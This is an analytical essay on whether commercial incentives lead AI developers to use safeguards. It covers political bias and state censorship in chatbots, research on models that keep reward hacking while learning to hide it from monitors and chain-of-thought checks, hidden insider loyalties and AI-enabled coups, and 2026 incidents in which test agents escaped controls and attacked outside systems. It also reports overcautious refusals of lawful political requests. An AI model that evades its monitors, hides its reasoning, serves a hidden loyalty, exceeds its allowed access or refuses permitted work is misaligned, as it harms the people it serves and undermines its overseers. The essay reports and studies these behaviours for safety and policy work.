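- Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared politicians' biographies in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia made conservatives sound more conservative and liberals more liberal. It showed no detectable extra bias towards Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money.

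A model's political lean doesn't by itself show that anyone steered the model. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test used its service for software developers and required a recommendation, which ChatGPT refuses to give. GPT's lean could come from its training data or its raters without OpenAI choosing it. The case that xAI steered Grok rests on the record of what xAI changed and when, together with Musk's public complaints.

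### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese developers restrict political answers because the law requires it. Since August 2023, generative AI services in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens the political system or national unity. Companies must prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models, the same techniques that developers use for safety. CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, counts 611 services that had completed the compulsory registration by November 2025.

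Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the five American models 0% to 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in caution or ability can't explain all of it. The Chinese model version that refused least predated the 2023 rules.

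The problems included false answers as well as refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may believe a false answer.

An experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely what the restrictions cover. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that models refused.

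| Models | About China | About a foreign country | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support. This resembles the Chinese state's censorship of social media, which earlier research found especially targets collective action.

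The models also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Three of the four correctly recognised such criticism 95% of the time as harmless to public order, in the narrow sense that it mobilised nobody. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict too much because they are penalised more for allowing forbidden content than for refusing permitted content. If so, part of the censorship serves developers' own interest in avoiding punishment.

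Neither study can prove that regulation caused the refusals or separate the effects of training from those of filters and data. American models also refused more requests about China than about other places, which suggests that Chinese law does not explain every such difference.

### Hiding the signs of a fault

Developers can use a monitor's alarms to find and repair whatever is teaching a model to misbehave. They can instead use the alarms in training, penalising the model whenever the monitor raises one. The model can then avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. If misbehaviour still earns a reward for completing the task, misbehaving undetected gets the model that reward without the penalty.

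A company under deadline has an obvious reason to use the penalty. Suppose a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 test runs and a monitor flags 180 of those 200. Repairing the faulty training tasks would take a month, while adding a penalty would take a day. After more training with the penalty, the model still cheats in 150 runs, but the monitor flags only 5. Alarms have fallen by 97% and cheating by 25%, so a manager who saw only the alarms would think the problem was almost solved.

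In Baker and colleagues' March 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

That precaution isn't always enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that signs of misconduct can disappear from the reasoning even when the monitor in training reads only the final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper offers two ways to reduce these effects.

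Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it according to one of two related monitors. They did three runs with each monitor, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements in training. The typical suspicion score at the end was zero in all six runs, but the rates of cheating varied widely.

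| Training | Typical suspicion score | Cheating in each run |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Second monitor | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |
| No monitor (one run) | 1 | 98% |

The researchers could tell the runs apart only by checking the programs with tests that hadn't counted towards the reward. Six runs of a small model can't show how often this happens at a large company, but they do show that a monitor's failure to flag anything proves little once training has rewarded the model for not being flagged.

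Training against a monitor can still be a legitimate way to reduce misconduct. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model in programming, medical advice and biography writing, with ten runs of each setup. In the programming tasks, simple penalties mostly failed. A simulated monitor that was right 70% or 90% of the time, with random mistakes, matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, which the model can learn to exploit.

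When a monitor's mistakes are random, the model can act only on how likely they are. With the 90%-accurate simulated monitor, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so honesty was the better strategy. By designing the monitors more carefully, Wong and colleagues reduced misconduct in the medical and biography tasks, in some cases to its level before training.

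A developer misuses the technique if it trains a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, then cites the lack of alarms as proof that the fault is gone, knowing that it may remain. A careful developer who trains against one monitor also checks the model's behaviour with a separate test that had no part in the training. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* warns that customers' preferences or regulators' demands may give developers a reason to train away the appearance of harmful intent. The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic that Redwood Research reviewed were accidental, though, so they are evidence of poor control rather than this kind of deception.

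### Safety results as publicity

A developer can also misrepresent an ordinary improvement as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with measures of their general ability. Many safety scores were highly correlated with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore raise those scores just by building a bigger model.

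If the correlation between a safety score and general ability is 0.9, differences in ability account statistically for 81% of the variation in the score (0.9²). Suppose a company's old model scores 62 out of 100 and its new one scores 82. If models as capable as the new one typically score 80, general progress could explain 18 of the 20 extra points. The company could truthfully advertise the whole 20-point gain and still give a false impression of how much safety work it had done.

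The extra 18 points may still be valuable. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers, which helps patients whatever the reason for the improvement. But the same model may be better at deceiving people or finding weaknesses in software, and a test whose scores rise with ability can miss these new dangers. *Safetywashing* recommends measuring safety in ways that researchers can separate from general ability.

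The study shows that companies have an opportunity to mislead, but not that any particular company has done so. Its results also come from the models and benchmarks available in 2024. Gray Swan's later tests of cheating found large differences between models from the same company, so we can't assume that every safety score simply follows ability. A buyer would have to compare models of similar ability to know what a developer's safety work had added.

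### The worry about hidden loyalties

The most serious possible misuse is secret training that makes a model serve a few insiders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more broadly capable than humans could let a small group seize power. Plotters have usually needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. An AI system that did the same work might not refuse, especially if its makers had trained it to obey them.

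A system with a hidden loyalty would favour those insiders only when it mattered. It might work normally for years as a programmer, a military planner or an adviser to ministers. According to the summary of the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), loyalties inserted during development could be difficult to detect. A loyal system might also pass its loyalty on to successors it helped to train.

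Ordinary testing could easily miss an AI system's hidden loyalty to insiders. If the loyalty affects one request in a million, 100,000 randomly chosen tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. In a service that handles a billion requests a day, it would affect about a thousand of them. Testers could improve their chances by choosing situations where insiders have the most to gain, but the insiders might also control the tests.

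A crude example of insider influence came in May 2025, when Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The Decoder reports that one member of staff acted alone. People noticed within hours because the change affected so many conversations. The incident shows that one employee could alter a widely used system, but not that an insider could give a model a loyalty that stays hidden through months of testing.

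A plot might also fail because training a large model involves many people and leaves records, either of which could expose the plan. xAI's trouble with Grok also suggests that developers can't yet steer models as precisely as a conspirator would need. But better techniques would remove some of that protection, because they could also make models follow harmful instructions more reliably.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one company's insiders couldn't control all of it. The danger remains hypothetical, but it would be irresponsible to rely on a developer's assurance that it had not built a system with secret loyalties.

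### Are these just product choices?

Companies are entitled to decide what kind of product to sell. A newspaper can have an editorial line, and some people may want a chatbot that flatters them or shares their politics. If every unpopular design choice counted as misuse, the term would mean little more than disapproval. The definition avoids this because it depends on whether the developer uses a technique for its stated purpose.

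A house style normally passes that test. A developer may train its model to be brief, cheerful or unwilling to swear without having to present this as a safety measure. But the company would be misusing the technique if it trained the model not to discuss a competitor's products and described the refusals as protection against harmful content.

A customer's lawful restriction is usually harmless too. A bank can tell its assistant to discuss only banking, and users will quickly discover the limit. Telling the assistant to deny that a complaints procedure exists would be different. The bank would be mainly responsible, but the developer would share responsibility if it had promised that its model would never deceive users in this way and had knowingly allowed the deception.

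State-ordered filters are harder to classify. A developer that openly refuses a question because the law forbids an answer takes part in censorship, but it doesn't disguise its own purpose as safety. It misuses the filter if it calls the restriction a neutral safety measure, deliberately gives false answers while advertising accuracy, or restricts more than the law requires and blames the law. Governments can also order neutrality. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* notes that President Trump has signed an order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but someone still has to decide what counts as neutral.

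Restrictions can spread beyond the country that imposed them. Fortune (2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. From Australia, the board's researchers sent ten commercial models identical political requests about ten countries. Some American models behaved as if the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere. This need not be misuse, since excessive caution or biased training data could produce the same result, but a user in Australia cannot tell which is the cause.

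When a developer is open about how it has shaped a chatbot, people can judge what they are using. Someone who dislikes an openly conservative chatbot can choose another, but that is much harder when the developer calls the chatbot neutral and can change its instructions overnight. Openness doesn't make every product choice acceptable, though. An openly flattering chatbot could still harm a vulnerable person, and labeling a model as censored doesn't restore the missing information.

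## The case that incentives favour using the techniques

A reply to the neglect argument is that a developer interested only in profit already has good reasons to use safeguards that work. It makes four claims:

- An unreliable AI system sells badly.
- Business buyers demand systems they can control.
- Accidents bring lawsuits and lost trust.
- A catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else.

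The first two claims are reasons to think that v, a safeguard's commercial value in the formula v + sh > c, is large. The last two are reasons to think that s, the share of any harm that the developer bears, is also large. If all four hold, developers will usually find working safeguards worth their cost.

### Two versions of the argument

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give a short version of this case in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk. The argument is that people create AI systems, so they can design safe ones and pass laws against unsafe ones. Even companies that care only about profit will invest in safety, because "unleashing catastrophe on the world would be bad for business".

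Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but reply that misbehaviour may be hard to foresee. They describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters and shields were useless. A developer that can't predict what a far more capable system has learned may fail to prevent a disaster, even if it very much wants to.

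This reply is mainly about developers that lack the right tools, but poor foresight can also lead a developer to neglect a tool it has. Suppose a lapse would cost a developer $500 million and has a 4% chance of happening this year. A monitor that prevented it would be worth $20 million. If the developer thinks the chance is only 1%, it will value the monitor at $5 million and refuse to pay $10 million for it. It makes this mistake even though it would bear the whole loss and has no competitors.

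In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations try a new system on unimportant work and trust it with more only if it performs well. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before giving it a more important job. They also predict that controlling AI will be a growing part of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

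They think market forces will give adequate incentives in many cases, and that regulation should fill the gaps. They acknowledge that their optimism might be misplaced if AI's competitive benefits are unusually large, or if a company is so powerful that its failure would cause much else to fail. They also exclude military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about races to deploy AI in products than about races to develop AI methods, which limits how far their argument applies to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using a research model that no customer had tried. Gradual adoption doesn't protect against damage that a system does before customers start using it.

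### The pauses and repairs of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work for safety in 2026, which is the best recent evidence that incentives favour using the techniques. The first four rows of the table come from accounts the two companies published in late August. OpenAI reported the last pause in November.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
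| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were outpacing reviewers, and reasoning had leaked into the reward |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
| July and August | Anthropic | Paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training tasks for several weeks | Break-ins during its tests |
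| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach and the abilities of its coming Astra model |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |

Anthropic's April measures are the strongest evidence that the company does not always put speed first, because it took them before it knew about the break-ins. Security work took priority over research where necessary. Some researchers moved from training new models to working on safeguards, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

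But these measures also protected Anthropic itself. Much of the security work made it harder for thieves to reach model weights and customers' data, and a breach of either would have badly harmed the company. Training tasks that reward cheating also produce a worse product. If the neglect argument is right, developers will still fund safeguards of this kind. In its security work, Anthropic overlooked the tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. This is consistent with companies protecting their own assets first, though Anthropic may simply not have thought of the risk.

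OpenAI's August changes were also substantial. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. For models of Astra's class, it extended chain-of-thought monitoring from training and evaluations to all other work in which the models could use tools.

OpenAI was under considerable pressure by then. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes calls from within the industry for a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it about a month later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches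 Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes, so it had reason to reassure investors.

Bad publicity may hurt an AI developer less than it would hurt an airline, because a report of a successful hack also advertises what the model can do. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called OpenAI's disclosure a publicity announcement first and an admission of fault second.

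OpenAI, too, extended its monitors to all such tests only after the breach, despite earlier evidence and warnings. An accident makes a developer take the risk more seriously and pay for the safeguard that would have prevented the accident. Developers can reasonably learn this way from small accidents, including other companies', but not from one too large to recover from.

Anthropic itself doubts that companies acting alone will do enough. It distinguishes its own decisions to put safety before speed from measures to prevent an industry-wide race to the bottom, which it thinks need coordination between companies and government. A company also has a commercial reason to prefer coordination, since a pause harms its business less if its competitors pause too.

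### Faults that buyers can see

Buyers quickly notice when a chatbot insults customers or an agent deletes the wrong file, and they can complain, demand a discount or switch suppliers. In Tsoy's model of competing chatbot firms, this pressure can push spending on safety above the level that maximises the industry's profit. Business buyers also have a strong reason to want agents they can stop and correct, because they answer to their own customers for what the agents do.

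Buyers can't learn much about a developer's risk of rare disasters from its record. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, there is about a 90% chance that neither has had one (0.999¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Buyers would then see two clean records, although one developer is ten times as likely as the other to have a disaster in any given year. If the careless developer has been cheaper or faster, it will probably have gained customers.

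Market pressure is also weaker when harms are delayed or have many possible causes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell whose product failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds do, so it is hard to hold a platform responsible. Meanwhile, TikTok's success has pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

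Buyers can't punish a fault they don't know about, such as a political slant the developer has hidden, or a monitor that no longer raises alarms because the model has learned not to trigger them. They may also reward a visible fault. The users who tried OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

### Can the law reach a test that goes wrong?

Courts and regulators can demand records that customers never see, so liability could give developers a reason to use safeguards that the market doesn't reward. California and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, are now testing whether existing law gives developers that reason.

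On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC, over the Hugging Face breach. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left off safeguards that it uses in public products, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, and argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

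The complaint closely matches the neglect argument, since it alleges a missing safeguard, a motive and harm to outsiders. But California still has to prove these allegations. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards.

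California is suing OpenAI under two laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order to end the practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

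The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 cases, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for a large developer. If it found that both defendants had misled a million customers about safety, and counted one violation per defendant for each customer, the penalty would be $5 billion. Surrendering profits might cost little, because OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the breach. A court order could matter more than either, since it could require OpenAI to monitor its tests regardless of cost.

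Other areas of law may fit such incidents badly. Hutchins points out that hacking laws punish people who knowingly break into a computer, and OpenAI may not have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. In product liability cases, the injured person often has to identify a design defect and a feasible alternative. A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that AI developers may resist such claims by arguing that nobody can trace a particular output to a specific piece of programming. That defence should be weaker if the company neglected to use a monitor it already had, because the monitor is the feasible alternative. Public nuisance claims against AI companies are new, and The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls Florida's earlier claim about ChatGPT an unusual approach that could set a precedent.

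The FTC is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on Axios' reporting, says each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The agency also planned to make executives testify.

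The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare the companies' promises with their conduct. Liability for false promises is a limited remedy for neglect, because a company can comply by promising less. Suppose a developer advertises that it monitors all its agents but monitors only 60% of them. It can pay to monitor the rest, or it can change the advertisement to "many of our agents" at almost no cost. California's nuisance claim would be harder to avoid this way, because a dangerous test is dangerous whatever the company says about it.

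The investigations have already had some effect. OpenAI gave California its higher count of incidents, which its customers and competitors had not seen. But a developer deciding whether to monitor a test doesn't know whether a court will hold it responsible for a resulting attack, and the victim may have to deal with the attack first. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

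### A company can lose only what it has

A developer certainly has something to fear from a catastrophe, but it can't lose more money than it is worth.

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and would pay for all the harm it caused until its money ran out. It is considering two precautions, each of which costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of one kind of accident.

| Accident | Total harm | Yearly chance without the precaution | Expected harm prevented | Company's expected loss prevented |
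|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | $100 billion | 4% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Catastrophic | $50 trillion | 0.1% | $25 billion | $0.25 billion |

The company gains by paying for the first precaution and loses by paying for the second, although the second prevents more than twelve times as much harm. Even perfectly enforced liability wouldn't change this.

The people who run the company may also care about their own safety, since a catastrophe could kill them too, but this adds little to the calculation. Jones uses a figure of about $100,000 for what people will pay to avoid a 1% chance of death. At that rate, if everyone at the company faced a 0.1% risk of death and the precaution halved it, each would pay about $5,000. Five thousand employees would together pay $25 million, a small part of the $1 billion cost. Concern for other people could make up the difference, but the favourable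 case is supposed to work without it.

### Lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines

Safety features can sell poorly even when they protect the buyer. In the 1950s Ford offered seat belts as an optional extra. According to an often-quoted figure of uncertain origin, only 2% of its customers paid the $27. Most Americans didn't wear seat belts for decades after the law required carmakers to fit them. The harm fell largely on the people who declined the protection, so externalities can't be the main explanation. Carmakers competed to give drivers what they wanted, and most drivers didn't want to pay for seat belts. If customers dislike strict filters, AI developers could similarly have less reason to use them.

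Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of safety bringing commercial success. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and now leads the industry in safety. Cruise and Uber were less careful. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise was due to shut down in 2025. Waymo's own figures, cited by the journalist Mathew Ingram, show 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over almost 100 million miles than human drivers would have had.

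Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these results, but a handful of companies is too few to show that it did. Waymo also had Google's money and could take its time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the example also shows the effect a regulator can have. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that, without enough regulation and clear standards, such companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly.

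Even Waymo has had to fix problems after its cars were on the road. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that it recalled the software on all its vehicles one June and suspended highway driving after a malfunction. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo also issued a recall because its cars could drive past stopped school buses, and that officials in Austin reported more cases after an earlier software update. Bystanders can see a car pass a school bus and read the company's name on its side, but nobody outside an AI company can watch its training runs in the same way.

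Aviation took decades to become safe. 2017 was the first year of the jet age without a death in a commercial passenger jet crash. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* gives part of the credit to the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents and publishes the lessons. Airlines therefore learned from many separate crashes, each of which left the rest of the industry intact.

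Drug companies test their products thoroughly today, and drug approval is a good example of incentives that favour safety, but lawmakers created many of those incentives after people had died. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States. Its manufacturer had not tested whether it was poisonous, and the law didn't require it to. Congress began requiring evidence of safety the following year, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

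Narayanan and Kapoor accept this history. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common and give examples from clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each case, companies could pass the costs of poor safety to others, and the race ended once regulation made them bear those costs. The journalist Derek Thompson concludes that a new technology normally goes through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

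In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, than restrict what AI companies can release. This would limit the damage from an attack whoever caused it, including a developer that had left a monitor off. But they point out that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies, so it doesn't push a developer to switch the monitor on. It would also leave others paying for protection, which is what California objects to.

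### Where the favourable case holds

| Kind of harm | Who is likely to notice | Do incentives favour the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent faults in a product | Customers, within days | Usually, unless customers like the fault |
| Theft of model weights or damage to the developer's systems | The developer | Yes, if it recognises the risk in time |
| Attacks on other organisations during tests | The victim, and perhaps later the developer | Mostly after an incident; the courts may strengthen the incentive |
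| Slow, hidden or disputed harm to users or society | Researchers and journalists, perhaps years later | Weakly |
| Rare catastrophe | Everyone, too late | Only up to what the company and its staff stand to lose |

A technique that a developer adopts to prevent one kind of harm can also prevent another. A monitor that stops an agent from cheating on a customer's task may also stop it from breaking into a stranger's computer. Commercial incentives could therefore motivate much of the work of inventing and improving safeguards against catastrophe. But they give a developer less reason to run those safeguards on an internal test, where no customer would benefit and the harm might fall on somebody else.

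## Rules and outside checks that change the incentives

Governments and insurers can raise the developer's share of the harm that a safeguard prevents, which is s in the formula v + sh > c. Governments and developers can also make every competitor pay for the same safeguard, so that nobody loses customers by using it. Both approaches work only if someone outside the company can tell whether the safeguard was running, and most of the measures in place by December 2026 deal with that problem.

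### Laws that require a plan

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

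SB 53 doesn't require any specific safeguard, so the state can hold a developer only to the safeguards in the developer's own framework. A company can therefore comply by promising less, as it can with advertising claims, although it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Chain-of-thought monitoring supports their case. A law written in 2025 might have required this method, but OpenAI already finds it can rely on it less and less.

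Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face breach and that the law's main sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The reportable incident closest to the breach is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but the deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law mostly doesn't require developers to report smaller lapses. This is a serious gap because regulators could learn most from these lapses, which happen more often and come before a disaster.

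New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act copies much of SB 53, including most of the definition of a reportable incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also creates an oversight office that can add reporting requirements. The office got its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

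Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation, then dropped the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that Illinois has kept the requirement in its SB 315, which starts in 2027. New York may return to the idea, since StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors.

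CSIS finds that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation, than any American state law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report. A code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets out how they can meet those duties. Developers still largely choose which techniques they use to reduce the risks they find.

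The federal government relies on access to models before release. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the White House considered compulsory review, but its June order created only a voluntary framework. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that participating companies give the government access up to 30 days before release. The government can also apply pressure through export controls. On 12 June it used them to bar people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July.

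| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a plan, follow it and report; no set safeguard |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Publish a plan and undergo outside evaluation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Assess and reduce risks, and report; no set technique |
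| US pre-release access | Voluntary | Nothing, unless it chooses to take part |

Testing a finished model shows the government what the model can do, but little about which monitors ran during its training. This testing also happens after the stages at which the 2026 lapses occurred. A developer that keeps a model unreleased, as Anthropic plans to do with Model 2, may never have to show it to anyone under this arrangement.

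The state laws may not last in their present form. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, not yet introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone has to look at a developer's records to find out whether it does what its published plan describes. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

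OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

This kind of access lets an evaluator measure coverage, which outsiders can rarely see. Before these agreements, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that the system didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when testing began, a gap that no test of a public product would have revealed.

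Random checks can easily miss rare lapses, but an evaluator with access to all the logs can count them if the logs are complete. At Anthropic, the setting that disabled the biological-weapons classifiers on contractor platforms also disabled logging, so a search of the logs would not have found the lapse. Evaluators therefore need a full list of the places where a model runs and the records from each.

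Redactions limit how well readers can check an outside evaluator's findings. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public shows some independence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement.

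Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of those companies' models. Sceptics in the industry point in particular to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic.

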